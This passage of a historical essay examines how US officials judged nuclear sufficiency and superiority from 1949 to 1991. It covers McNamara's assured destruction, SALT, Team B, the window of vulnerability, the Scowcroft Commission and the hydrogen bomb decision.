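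This is strong evidence that the criteria did not produce the number. The war plans are further evidence, because McNamara never changed them to match the doctrine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Assured destruction worked mainly as an argument about budgets. *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966* connects it with Johnson's need to restrain military spending to pay for social programmes.

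Although the criterion was chosen to defend a particular number of missiles, it later let McNamara tell the Air Force that more missiles would not improve deterrence, whatever the Soviet Union had. Without such a standard, he would have had to reconsider the size of the force with each year's intelligence estimate.

### The San Francisco speech

On 18 September 1967 McNamara described the build-up publicly in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (McNamara, 1967). The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 656 Polaris missiles and about 600 long-range bombers. He said that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of these would destroy over a third of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry if they reached the country. Some of the others were also needed, because a Soviet attack, mechanical failures and defences would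 stop some weapons from arriving.

He also admitted that American superiority in warheads was greater than the government had originally planned and more than it needed. He explained that in 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but could have built many, so he had prepared for the "worst plausible case". With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have built so large an arsenal. He still thought the decision had been right, given what he knew at the time.

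The records from 1961 support only part of this. McNamara told Kennedy that if the most likely estimates were correct, the forces he planned should give the United States "a substantial military superiority" even after a Soviet attack. So he had planned for superiority, at least as the probable result. His information was also better than the speech implied. His 1961 forecast of 200 to 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1964 agreed well with the March 1963 intelligence estimate of 250 to 325, reported in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963). He could not know how many the Soviet Union would have in 1967, because its leaders might not yet have decided.

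In the best-known part of the speech, McNamara said that a build-up on either side "necessarily" triggers a reaction on the other, whatever either side intends, and that new nuclear weapons have a "mad momentum" of their own. This was a version of the security dilemma. Three months earlier, at a summit in New Jersey, he had tried to explain the danger of missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021). McNamara then used the San Francisco speech to endorse a small American ABM system, supposedly against China.

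Some decisions fit the claim well. When the Soviet Union began building a defence around Moscow, McNamara recommended new submarine missiles and devices to help warheads get through it. He also thought the Soviet Union was spreading small missiles among protected silos because it feared an American first strike. The pace of Soviet deployment fits less well, because it accelerated after McNamara had stopped adding Minutemen. This could have been a delayed reaction to the American build-up of 1961, or the Soviet Union might have tried to catch up anyway. In March 1963 American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, but judged it "far from willing" to remain inferior.

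Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who had warned that American bombers were vulnerable, later dismissed the action-reaction idea as a "portentous tautology". Harold Brown, who later became defence secretary, observed that the Soviet Union built up whether the United States did or not. Even Kaysen doubted that 250 fewer Minutemen would affect Soviet plans much, unless Washington told Moscow about the reduction. McNamara had argued in late 1966 that strong American forces could discourage Soviet programmes by making them too expensive, which is nearly the opposite of saying that those forces must provoke a Soviet response. The action-reaction idea explains the kinds of weapons each side chose better than the number it built.

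### A ceiling on missiles

The Minuteman force was larger than deterrence required, except on very pessimistic assumptions, and most of Kennedy's advisers had thought so from the start. McNamara kept building towards it for years after he knew there was no missile gap. In that respect the United States, as the leader, behaved as sceptics of such promises would expect.

But McNamara also stopped expanding the Minuteman force, even though the United States was on course to lose most or all of its lead in launchers. In late 1966 he recommended keeping 1,000 Minutemen, while his own figures projected up to 1,000 Soviet ICBMs by 1971, against 1,045 American ones. That December he and the Joint Chiefs took their remaining disagreements to the president. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) lists the nuclear ones as missile defence, a new bomber and a new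 ICBM; the number of Minutemen was no longer among them. McNamara could accept a shrinking lead because assured destruction required only enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, which the United States could have even if the Soviet Union had just as many.

However, the ceiling applied only to missiles, and the build-up in warheads was about to speed up again. In the same 1966 plan, McNamara recommended MIRVs for 400 of the 1,000 Minutemen and for the new Poseidon missiles on 31 submarines. Each of the 400 Minutemen would carry three warheads, bringing the total for the 1,000 missiles to 1,800.

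## New standards and new alarms, 1969–1991

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the year the Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBMs. American leaders could no longer promise superiority on every count, so they had to say what would be enough, and over the next twelve years they gave four different answers.

### From sufficiency to a margin of safety

A week after taking office, Nixon told reporters that he preferred the word "sufficiency" to "superiority" or "parity." His officials later defined it by four conditions. American forces had to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, give the Soviet Union no reason to strike first in a crisis, prevent it from doing far more damage than it would suffer, and stop small or accidental attacks. The first condition restated assured destruction. The third depended on how the two sides compared, so a Soviet build-up could now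 make American forces insufficient even if they could still retaliate.

The second answer came from Congress in 1972. That year's agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 ICBMs and the United States with 1,054. It did not limit bombers or warheads, in which the United States was ahead. Congress approved the agreement but adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that no future treaty limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

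In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, adopted "essential equivalence" as the standard. American and Soviet forces could differ in their parts but had to be roughly equal overall, and both allies and Soviet leaders had to see them as equal. Because appearances now counted, any visible Soviet advantage could be a problem, whether or not it would matter in a war. In 1980 Ronald Reagan campaigned on restoring a "margin of safety", which implied a lead of unspecified size.

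The required margin from the earlier test, *M*, was around or slightly below zero under sufficiency, zero for Jackson and Schlesinger, and above zero for Reagan. It rose during the 1970s, after the lead in launchers had gone. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the 1972 agreement, made a similar shift. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), he called strategic superiority meaningless in 1974, but by 1979 he thought American superiority had been valuable.

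The negotiators met Jackson's condition, at least for launchers. In 1974 the two governments agreed on equal ceilings for missile launchers and bombers, and they kept the ceilings equal in the SALT II treaty of 1979. Critics then objected that the treaty preserved a Soviet advantage in throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry (Podvig 2008, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*). There was a good reason to care about payload, although the objection looks like a change of standard. Once a missile could carry several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs), a large missile was worth much more than a small one.

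### Ahead by which measure?

In 1975 a politician could truthfully say that the United States was behind, level with or ahead of the Soviet Union in strategic nuclear forces, depending on the measure. The Soviet Union had about 50 percent more ICBM launchers, but each country had around 2,200 ICBM warheads. The United States was far ahead in total strategic warheads, including those on submarines and bombers, and its lead had been growing because it had started putting multiple warheads on missiles in 1970.

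The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), a panel appointed by Reagan, published a fuller set of figures, which were just as mixed.

| Measure in 1983 | United States | Soviet Union | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICBM launchers | 1,047 | Nearly 1,400 | Soviet Union |
| ICBM warheads | About 2,150 | Over 5,000 | Soviet Union |
| ICBM throw-weight | 1 | About 4 | Soviet Union |
| Missiles on submarines | 568 | 950 | Soviet Union |
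| Warheads on those missiles | About 5,000 | Almost 2,000 | United States |
| Long-range bombers | About 330 | About 150 | United States |
| Warheads on all these missiles | About 7,150 | About 7,000 | Level |

People focused on different rows depending on the kind of war they had in mind. Those who feared a Soviet attack on American missiles looked at the first three rows, because ICBMs were the most accurate missiles and the best for destroying silos. Those who cared mainly about retaliation looked at the fifth row, because submarines were the hardest weapons to find.

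Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, proposed a more sophisticated measure in 1976, comparing the throw-weight each side would have left after a first exchange. The intelligence agencies soon adopted similar measures. This approach was better in principle than counting weapons in peacetime, but it required figures for the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos. American analysts knew much less about these than about the number of launchers.

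Officials also chose which countries to count. CIA analysts wanted to compare the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact with all of NATO, since neither superpower would fight alone in Europe. Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the CIA's leaders resisted this comparison in the early 1980s, and that people who wanted to emphasise the Soviet threat did not want to make it look smaller by counting the forces of America's allies.

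### Wohlstetter's test of old forecasts

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who had warned about vulnerable bombers in 1959, showed in the journal *Foreign Policy* that American forecasts of Soviet strategic forces had usually been too low. This contradicted the claim that American officials had always inflated Soviet strength. He compared the predictions of Soviet ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers that defence secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with what the Soviet Union had actually deployed by the forecast dates. Most predictions were ranges, so he tested the bottom, middle and top separately. Even the top of the range was high enough in only 9 of 51 cases, and the middle in only 2.

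The National Intelligence Estimates from those years, which Garthoff went through one by one, show the same pattern for ICBMs.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

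Budget interests can't explain these errors. In 1964 the Air Force dissented with a higher forecast, as usual, but its range of 600 to 900 was also far too low. The agencies had made similar mistakes about weapons aimed at Europe and Asia. In June 1961 they expected the Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missile force to level off at about 300 launchers, but it reached 709.

The forecasts were too low mainly because analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent", which would require a few hundred protected missiles. In 1964 they wrote that they did not expect the Soviet Union to try to match the American total, and they repeated this for four years. Garthoff finds their reasoning hard to understand, since the United States also said it wanted deterrence and was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. The analysts had probably also overcorrected after the missile gap,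 when they were embarrassed for having assumed that Moscow wanted a huge force.

Wohlstetter's evidence seriously weakens the broadest version of the inflation thesis. An essay in The New York Review of Books from a later treaty debate claimed that twenty years of predictions about the Soviet threat had been "consistently exaggerated", which is false for Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s. The Cato Institute claims, more carefully, that the United States has inflated every threat it came to accept as significant. The underestimates of the 1960s hardly count against this claim, because it excludes dangers that officials played down at the time.

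The test has weaknesses too. Its period begins just after the missile gap, so it leaves out the largest overestimates. The 51 cases are also not independent. An analyst who misjudged Soviet aims in 1965 would get the numbers wrong for 1968, 1969 and 1970, and probably for submarines as well as ICBMs. So the count is good evidence of one misjudgement that lasted about five years, but weaker evidence of a permanent tendency to underestimate.

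It also covered only the number of weapons, while the agencies were overestimating some Soviet technology. In the late 1960s they allowed for up to 7,000 Soviet anti-ballistic missile launchers, but the Soviet Union built only a limited system around Moscow. They also repeatedly expected Soviet MIRVs sooner than they came.

One of these disputes became political. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* describes how Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress in 1969 that the large Soviet SS-9 missile carried MIRVs or soon would. Laird was asking Congress to pay for a missile defence at the time. The CIA's estimators disagreed with him. Kissinger pressed them to reconsider, and they changed their wording but not their conclusion. Later that year Laird's office objected to a paragraph in the next estimate, which said the Soviet Union could not expect to gain the ability to attack without suffering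 unacceptable retaliation. The CIA's director removed the paragraph, and the State Department put it back as a dissent. Within about a year everyone accepted that the SS-9 did not carry MIRVs.

Wohlstetter wanted to refute a narrower claim than the inflation thesis, namely that the United States routinely overestimated the Soviet Union and so drove an arms race. He succeeded for missile numbers in the 1960s. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with him that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. But Gray thought the popular belief in a race was not unreasonable, because each country watched the other's programmes almost desperately.

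### Team B

By the mid-1970s several members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the estimates still understated the threat. They proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data and write a competing assessment. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions, missile accuracy and air defence. The third, which became famous as "Team B", dealt with Soviet aims. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it. The other members were William Van Cleave, a professor of strategic studies; Thomas Wolfe of RAND; and two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. Its advisers included Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, then an arms control official.

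Team B's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organisers deliberately chose members who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. They asked the panel whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies' estimates allowed. The panel had at most twelve weeks, which it admitted was too short.

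Team B accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It said CIA analysts relied too heavily on "hard" data from satellites and other technical sources, then interpreted the data using the American idea that nuclear weapons are useful only for deterrence. The panel gave more weight to Soviet military writings and political doctrine. It also considered Soviet programmes together, reasoning that missiles, civil defence and air defence might each look modest but add up to a plan for surviving and winning a nuclear war.

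The first criticism was fair, and it explains the underestimates of the 1960s well. But even a correct account of what Soviet leaders hoped for would not show what they could afford or expected to achieve. Team B chose not to assess American forces or the Soviet Union's chances of success, so it could not tell who was ahead. It still warned that Soviet leaders might expect to gain enough superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly, and that the threat could peak between 1980 and 1983.

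| Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| The Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile missile defence | It did not |
| The CIA was wrong to expect few SS-16 mobile ICBMs | The Soviet Union put none into regular service |
| Civilian needs were not limiting strategic forces and probably would not soon | Growth in Soviet military spending had just slowed, and stayed slow for nine years |

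Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate were wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger. He was not neutral, since he had argued against the same school of thought in the 1970s, but the outcomes mostly support him. Podvig's evidence from Soviet archives makes Team B's error about the SS-16 look more reasonable. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union planned to deploy about 260 of these missiles by 1985, but it found the design unsatisfactory and gave it up in the SALT II talks.

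Team B's treatment of missing evidence is harder to defend. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a new way to detect submarines without using sound, and the panel found this worrying rather than reassuring. In 1960 the Air Force had made a similar argument about hidden missile sites, but it could at least point to large areas that nobody had photographed.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's later report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, found that outside review was a legitimate idea and that the outsiders had made some valid technical criticisms, but objected that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to judge which side's estimates were right. Team B still has defenders, including the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the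 Archives* (2025), whose commentary finds some of the same faults in present-day American assessments.

Team B's direct influence on the estimates was probably small. The military services had been saying since 1974 that the Soviet Union expected the balance to shift decisively in its favour, and in December 1976 they went further in their dissents. The panel supported their view, and its conclusions quickly reached the press. Its members probably believed what they wrote, but the organisers had asked them to argue that the danger was greater, and outsiders could easily mistake the result for disinterested analysis.

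### The window of vulnerability

In the most influential alarm of the period, officials feared that Soviet warheads were becoming accurate enough to destroy nearly all of the 1,000 Minuteman and 54 older Titan missiles in American silos. A common calculation in the late 1970s was that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90% of the force with as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. Ten warheads on each of the 210 would allow two for almost every silo.

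After a Soviet attack on America's land-based missiles, the argument went, an American president would still have submarines and bombers, but submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos and bombers would take hours to arrive. The president could attack Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American ones. So the president might do nothing, and Soviet leaders, knowing this, might take more risks in a crisis. New American missiles would solve the problem in the mid to late 1980s, but until then there would be a "window of vulnerability".

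The window depended on accuracy. Analysts measure this by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads would land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance *R* of it, the chance that one warhead succeeds is about

*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²).

Suppose *R* is 300 metres and every warhead works. With a CEP of 250 metres, *P* is 63%, and two warheads would destroy the silo 86% of the time. With a CEP of 400 metres, *P* is 32%, and two warheads would succeed 54% of the time. Out of 1,000 silos, about 140 would survive an attack by the more accurate missile and about 460 would survive an attack by the less accurate one, so a planner could not count on the less accurate missile to disarm an opponent.

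These two distances are close to the figures in the real dispute. American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles that entered service from 1979 had a CEP of about 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400 metres, according to figures Podvig found in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party leadership. The Soviet tests covered a shorter distance than a flight to the United States, so the missiles would probably have been less accurate in a war. The Soviet Union did not deploy ICBMs with a CEP of 220 metres until 1988.

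Americans also overestimated how well Soviet missiles were protected. They thought Soviet silos could withstand a blast pressure of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more. In 1979 the strongest could withstand 1,500, and about 40% could withstand 150 or less. Podvig concludes that there was never a window of vulnerability. Even in 1991, by his calculation, Soviet ICBMs were barely as capable of destroying silos as American intelligence had thought they were ten years earlier.

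Podvig's evidence on Soviet intentions points the same way but is less conclusive. In a debate around 1970 that insiders called the "small civil war", Soviet leaders chose missiles in protected silos over a vulnerable force suited mainly to striking first. They later spent heavily on mobile missiles, early warning, and electronics that could survive a nuclear attack, and they did not deploy a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate. This looks like a force for retaliation, but a country that wanted to be able to strike first would also want to protect its missiles.

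Podvig and Garthoff disagree about Team B's part in the alarm. Podvig notes that after 1976 the agencies cut their figure for the CEP of the first Soviet MIRV missiles from 470 metres to 400, in the direction Team B had urged. The correct figure was about 700. Garthoff attributes the more damaging error to Soviet flight tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which seemed to go better than analysts had expected. Garthoff is probably right, because the first change made little difference to the estimated threat, while the second brought the expected date of Minuteman vulnerability forward to 1980 or 1981.

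### The Scowcroft Commission

Reagan took office warning about the window of vulnerability, but his administration could not find an acceptable place to put the ten-warhead MX, the missile meant to close it. In January 1983 he asked the President's Commission on Strategic Forces, led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, to review the problem. Schlesinger, Kissinger and Laird were among its advisers.

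The commission accepted the high estimates of Soviet accuracy and said that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all American ICBM silos. But it said that this vulnerability, "viewed in isolation", was the wrong thing to worry about, because the Soviet Union would also have to deal with American bombers and submarines.

The reason was that Soviet submarines could hit American bomber bases within minutes, but Soviet ICBMs needed much longer to reach the silos. If the Soviet Union timed both attacks to land together, warning of the ICBMs would give most bombers on alert time to escape. If it launched both at once, nuclear weapons would explode on the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before any reached the silos. A president could then launch the American ICBMs without relying on warning systems alone. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces therefore recommended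 putting 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos, the kind whose vulnerability had caused the alarm. For the longer term, it proposed a small missile with one warhead, which would be a less attractive target.

Most of this reasoning was available long before 1983. In their 1973 estimate, the agencies noted that a threat to Minuteman would not threaten the American deterrent as a whole. In a 1980 estimate, they calculated that the surviving ICBMs and the other American forces could destroy more than 70% of the Soviet economy by value. Officials who spoke only about the silos therefore left out something their own analysts had told them.

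However, the commission did not use the broader measure to argue for building less, but gave new reasons for the MX, including the Soviet advantage in destroying protected targets and the need to gain bargaining power in arms talks and show national will. The Belfer Center describes the commission's main aim as a political compromise on the MX, not a technical solution to vulnerability. Reagan endorsed the recommendations within two weeks. In their 1984–85 estimate, the agencies postponed the date of Minuteman vulnerability to the early 1990s because of new evidence on accuracy.

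### The CIA marks its own forecasts

In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces. According to Garthoff's summary, the agencies had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces in every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986. They had predicted that 10 of 17 new systems would appear earlier than they did, and only one later. The number of Soviet warheads stayed within the forecast range until 1977, but from 1978 to 1985 even the bottom of the range was too high. The worst error concerned a new heavy bomber, which analysts in 1972 had expected to see in 1978 but which arrived in 1988.

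In an honest review in 1989, the CIA could check old forecasts only against newer American intelligence. It concluded that analysts in the early 1970s had tended to underestimate Soviet missile accuracy. But according to Soviet figures published later, the first Soviet MIRV missiles were even less accurate than those analysts had thought.

The agencies were also slow to correct the public record. Until 1982 they estimated that Soviet military spending was growing by 4% to 5% a year, and officials under both Jimmy Carter and Reagan used this estimate to argue for larger American budgets. CIA analysts then found that the rate since 1976 had been about 2%, with almost no growth in weapons purchases, and told a congressional committee in 1983. Garthoff writes that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, stopped mentioning the subject. The original figure was an honest error, but the officials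 who had publicised it should also have publicised the correction.

### Better estimates or larger margins?

Large errors in both directions give a leader good reason to admit a large *e*, the allowance for error, but they do not by themselves show that the leader should build more.

Like McNamara, intelligence officers often thought it safer to err on the high side. This is reasonable if a state really is close to defeat, but the United States was not in the 1960s. The agencies underestimated the 1970 Soviet ICBM force by about half, but the United States could still retaliate, because McNamara had planned against more than the expected threat and had put many weapons on submarines. Overestimates can also be dangerous if they alarm the rival. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for a surprise American nuclear attack, and the alert peaked in late 1983.

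A margin based on a past underestimate can also make a later overestimate worse. The midpoint of the 1965 forecast for 1970 was 650 launchers, about half the actual number, so an analyst correcting for that error would have doubled later forecasts. In 1981–82 the agencies predicted about 10,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by 1988, although Soviet plans called for at most 6,500. Doubling the forecast would have raised it to 20,000.

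Better information would have helped more with estimates of missile accuracy and silos, which concerned existing weapons, than with the forecasts of the 1960s. Satellites already gave good counts of deployed missiles, and the agencies were usually right about the next year or two. They were wrong about what the Soviet Union would have in five or ten years, partly because they misjudged its aims and partly because Soviet leaders may not yet have decided what to build.

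The 1972 agreement reduced this uncertainty for launchers more than any improvement in analysis had. Once both sides accepted a limit that satellites could check, analysts no longer had to guess how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would want in 1977. But because the agreement limited launchers and not warheads, it encouraged both countries to build large missiles that carried as many warheads as possible.

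## Decisions to press on or hold back while ahead, 1949–1991

The alarms over bombers and missiles concerned how many weapons the United States needed of types it already planned to have. On at least five occasions between 1949 and 1991, presidents decided whether to develop, test or keep a type of weapon at all, while some of their advisers argued that the country was safe enough without it. They went ahead with the hydrogen bomb and with missiles carrying several warheads, but gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, biological weapons and most short-range nuclear weapons. If restraint depends on a large lead, the American lead should have looked larger when presidents held back than when they went ahead.

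### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than American analysts expected. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons. On 5 October he proposed an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb. "That is the way to stay ahead", he told his colleagues in a memorandum quoted in The New York Review of Books. The weapon, which scientists then called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to start fusion in heavy hydrogen, but nobody yet knew how to make it work.

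The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to make developing the hydrogen bomb a high priority. They were led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme, even though they gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. Six wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to make the commitment conditional on a similar Soviet pledge.

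Both groups thought the atomic stockpile made restraint safe. If the Soviet Union built a Super and used it, the six wrote, reprisals with "our large stock of atomic bombs" would be "comparably effective". The committee expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. This fits the rule of thumb that the area a blast destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy:

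100^(2/3) ≈ 22 and 1,000^(2/3) = 100.

It would take about 100 ordinary bombs, well spread out, to damage as much area as the largest Super the committee had in mind. The United States had about 170 bombs at the end of 1949, according to figures the government declassified much later. Together they could damage as much area as fewer than two of the largest Supers or about eight of the smallest. The committee's claim was therefore weak for the 1949 stockpile, but the stockpile was growing fast, and the committee also recommended making more bomb material. The claim was more plausible for the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union might have had a few Supers and the United States would have had atomic bombs for every large Soviet city.

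The commission split three to two against developing the Super. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the chairman's memorandum to President Truman, records that all five members accepted two points. The Soviet Union could probably build a Super about as quickly as the United States, and by 1956 Supers might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy, compared with putting the same effort into atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, who opposed the Super, concluded that the atomic stockpile would go on deterring the Soviet Union without it. Henry Smyth, also opposed, added that Truman could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead.

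Strauss answered on 25 November in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), arguing that the United States "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy" and should not give up any weapon the enemy could be expected to have. He thought the bomb might take only two years to develop, so a Soviet project begun some years earlier could be nearly finished. As a precedent he cited the "5:3:3 naval ratio", apparently meaning the 5:5:3 ratio of the 1922 Washington treaty. This was an odd precedent, because the United States had obtained parity with Britain in that treaty by agreeing to stop building battleships.

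Strauss and the committee measured the lead differently. The committee asked how much damage the United States could do in reply, so a large stock of one weapon could make up for the absence of another. Strauss compared the two countries one type of weapon at a time and required at least equality in each. By his rule, no number of atomic bombs could make it safe to do without a Super. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) took the same view two days before Strauss's letter, writing that Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb without American possession "would be intolerable". They also disputed the committee's view of the weapon's value, expecting the largest hydrogen bombs to make better use of scarce uranium ore.

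Nobody knew whether the United States led in hydrogen bombs, or by how much, because there was no evidence about the Soviet programme. The size of the lead in atomic bombs was also secret from some of the people advising on whether it was enough. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs the country had and never asked.

On 31 January 1950 Truman met Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence for seven minutes. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. His question did not address the committee's argument, because a rival that could build the bomb might still gain little from it. It also left out how long the Soviet Union would take and whether the United States would notice in time, although the commission had told Truman that it expected to detect a first Soviet test.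 Truman's announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), says that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy, which meant that no American lead, however large, would end it.

### How far behind the United States could have fallen

Strauss later claimed that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test, it might not have had time to catch up. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the bomb and later run the Pentagon's research, checked this claim against the dates.

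York considered what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had not followed his example. The first event to alarm Washington would have been the Soviet test of August 1953. That bomb got some of its energy from fusion and yielded a few hundred kilotons, but its design could not be scaled up indefinitely as a true superbomb could. The United States had already tested a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb in November 1952, so it would still have matched the Soviet Union in the damage one bomb could do.

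York assumed that the United States would then have started a crash programme. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first superbomb test, a 10-megaton explosion called Mike. At the same pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have led to a test in the spring of 1956. York thought it might have gone faster, because computers were much better by 1953 and scientists would have gone on studying fusion on a small scale. The Soviet date was harder to guess. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet test still came in November 1955, as it did in reality. In the most probable case, it came two or three years later, because Soviet scientists would not have had Mike to show them that a better design existed.

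| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American lead | Three years | About one to three years | Between two months ahead and five months behind |

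Five months would have mattered little, since building a large number of usable weapons usually takes years after a first test, and the United States had more factories. York concluded that following the committee's advice would almost surely not have led to disaster.

The weakest part of this reconstruction is the assumption that a crucial invention would have arrived on schedule. *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction* (Goncharov, 1997), a history by a Russian weapons scientist, describes how the invention came about. In 1946 Klaus Fuchs, who was also a Soviet spy, and John von Neumann proposed using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress and ignite a small amount of fusion fuel. Nobody saw the idea's full potential for five years. Then in January 1951 Stanislaw Ulam, who was trying to improve ordinary atomic bombs, thought of using one explosion to compress a separate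 second stage. Edward Teller, the Super's main advocate, adapted the idea to use radiation. Preparations for a fusion test, which the US government had approved as part of its response to the Soviet bomb, helped both men.

Ulam's part of the invention could have happened without Truman's decision, but Teller's might have come later. If the invention had taken a year longer than York allowed, the United States would have been 17 months behind the Soviet Union in the worst case, instead of five. That would have been uncomfortable, though the United States would have had a large stock of fission bombs throughout. York may also have overstated how much the Mike test helped the Soviet Union. He suggested that the test's fallout might have contained useful clues, but Soviet weapon scientists later said they had learnt nothing from it.

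Here too, which country was ahead depends on the measure. The United States exploded a superbomb, Mike, three years before the Soviet Union did, but Mike was a huge refrigerated apparatus that no aircraft could carry. The Soviet Union dropped its own superbomb from an aircraft in November 1955, and the first American airdrop followed in May 1956. By then the United States had tested designs that could easily be made into bombs, so the Soviet lead in airdrops meant little.

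York's argument also does not show that American restraint would have stopped the Soviet Union. Soviet theorists had been working on the problem since June 1946, helped by intelligence on the American work. The Soviet government ordered a full development programme on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, which suggests that the announcement had some effect on the pace of work already under way. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not understand why Oppenheimer expected Stalin to follow an American example, and nobody has found good evidence that Stalin would have.

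McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that York was right about the technology but had misjudged the politics. A president who had held back alone and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage, even if the country was in no danger. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but should also have been offered a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which Fermi and Rabi had nearly proposed. The ban would have needed no inspectors, because no country could be sure of having the weapon without testing it, and other countries could detect a test. The ground given up, called *c* earlier, would have been limited to whatever the Soviet Union could achieve before its first explosion. No one studied the idea for Truman. By 1952, when the scientist Vannevar Bush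 urged Acheson to try to stop the first test, the programme had too much momentum.

### The test moratorium and the Limited Test Ban

Eisenhower, the next president, came closer to Fermi and Rabi's idea. In April 1958 his science advisers told him that ending nuclear tests would benefit the United States overall, because it was ahead in warhead design and a halt on both sides would tend to preserve its lead. The Defense Department and Strauss, who by then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that the United States still had weapons to perfect and that the Soviet Union might test in secret. Eisenhower sided with his scientists and suspended American tests from 31 October 1958, on condition that the Soviet Union stopped too. The Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in the first days of November.

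The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of at least 50 megatons. The Soviet Union had plainly been preparing for some time. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the country had learnt "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

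The Soviet Union's gains were mostly in very large weapons, which made the American lead harder to describe when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. McNamara told the Senate that the United States was well ahead in missiles and bombers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the United States led in smaller warheads, but thought the Soviet Union led in the most powerful ones and that the treaty could stop the United States from catching up.

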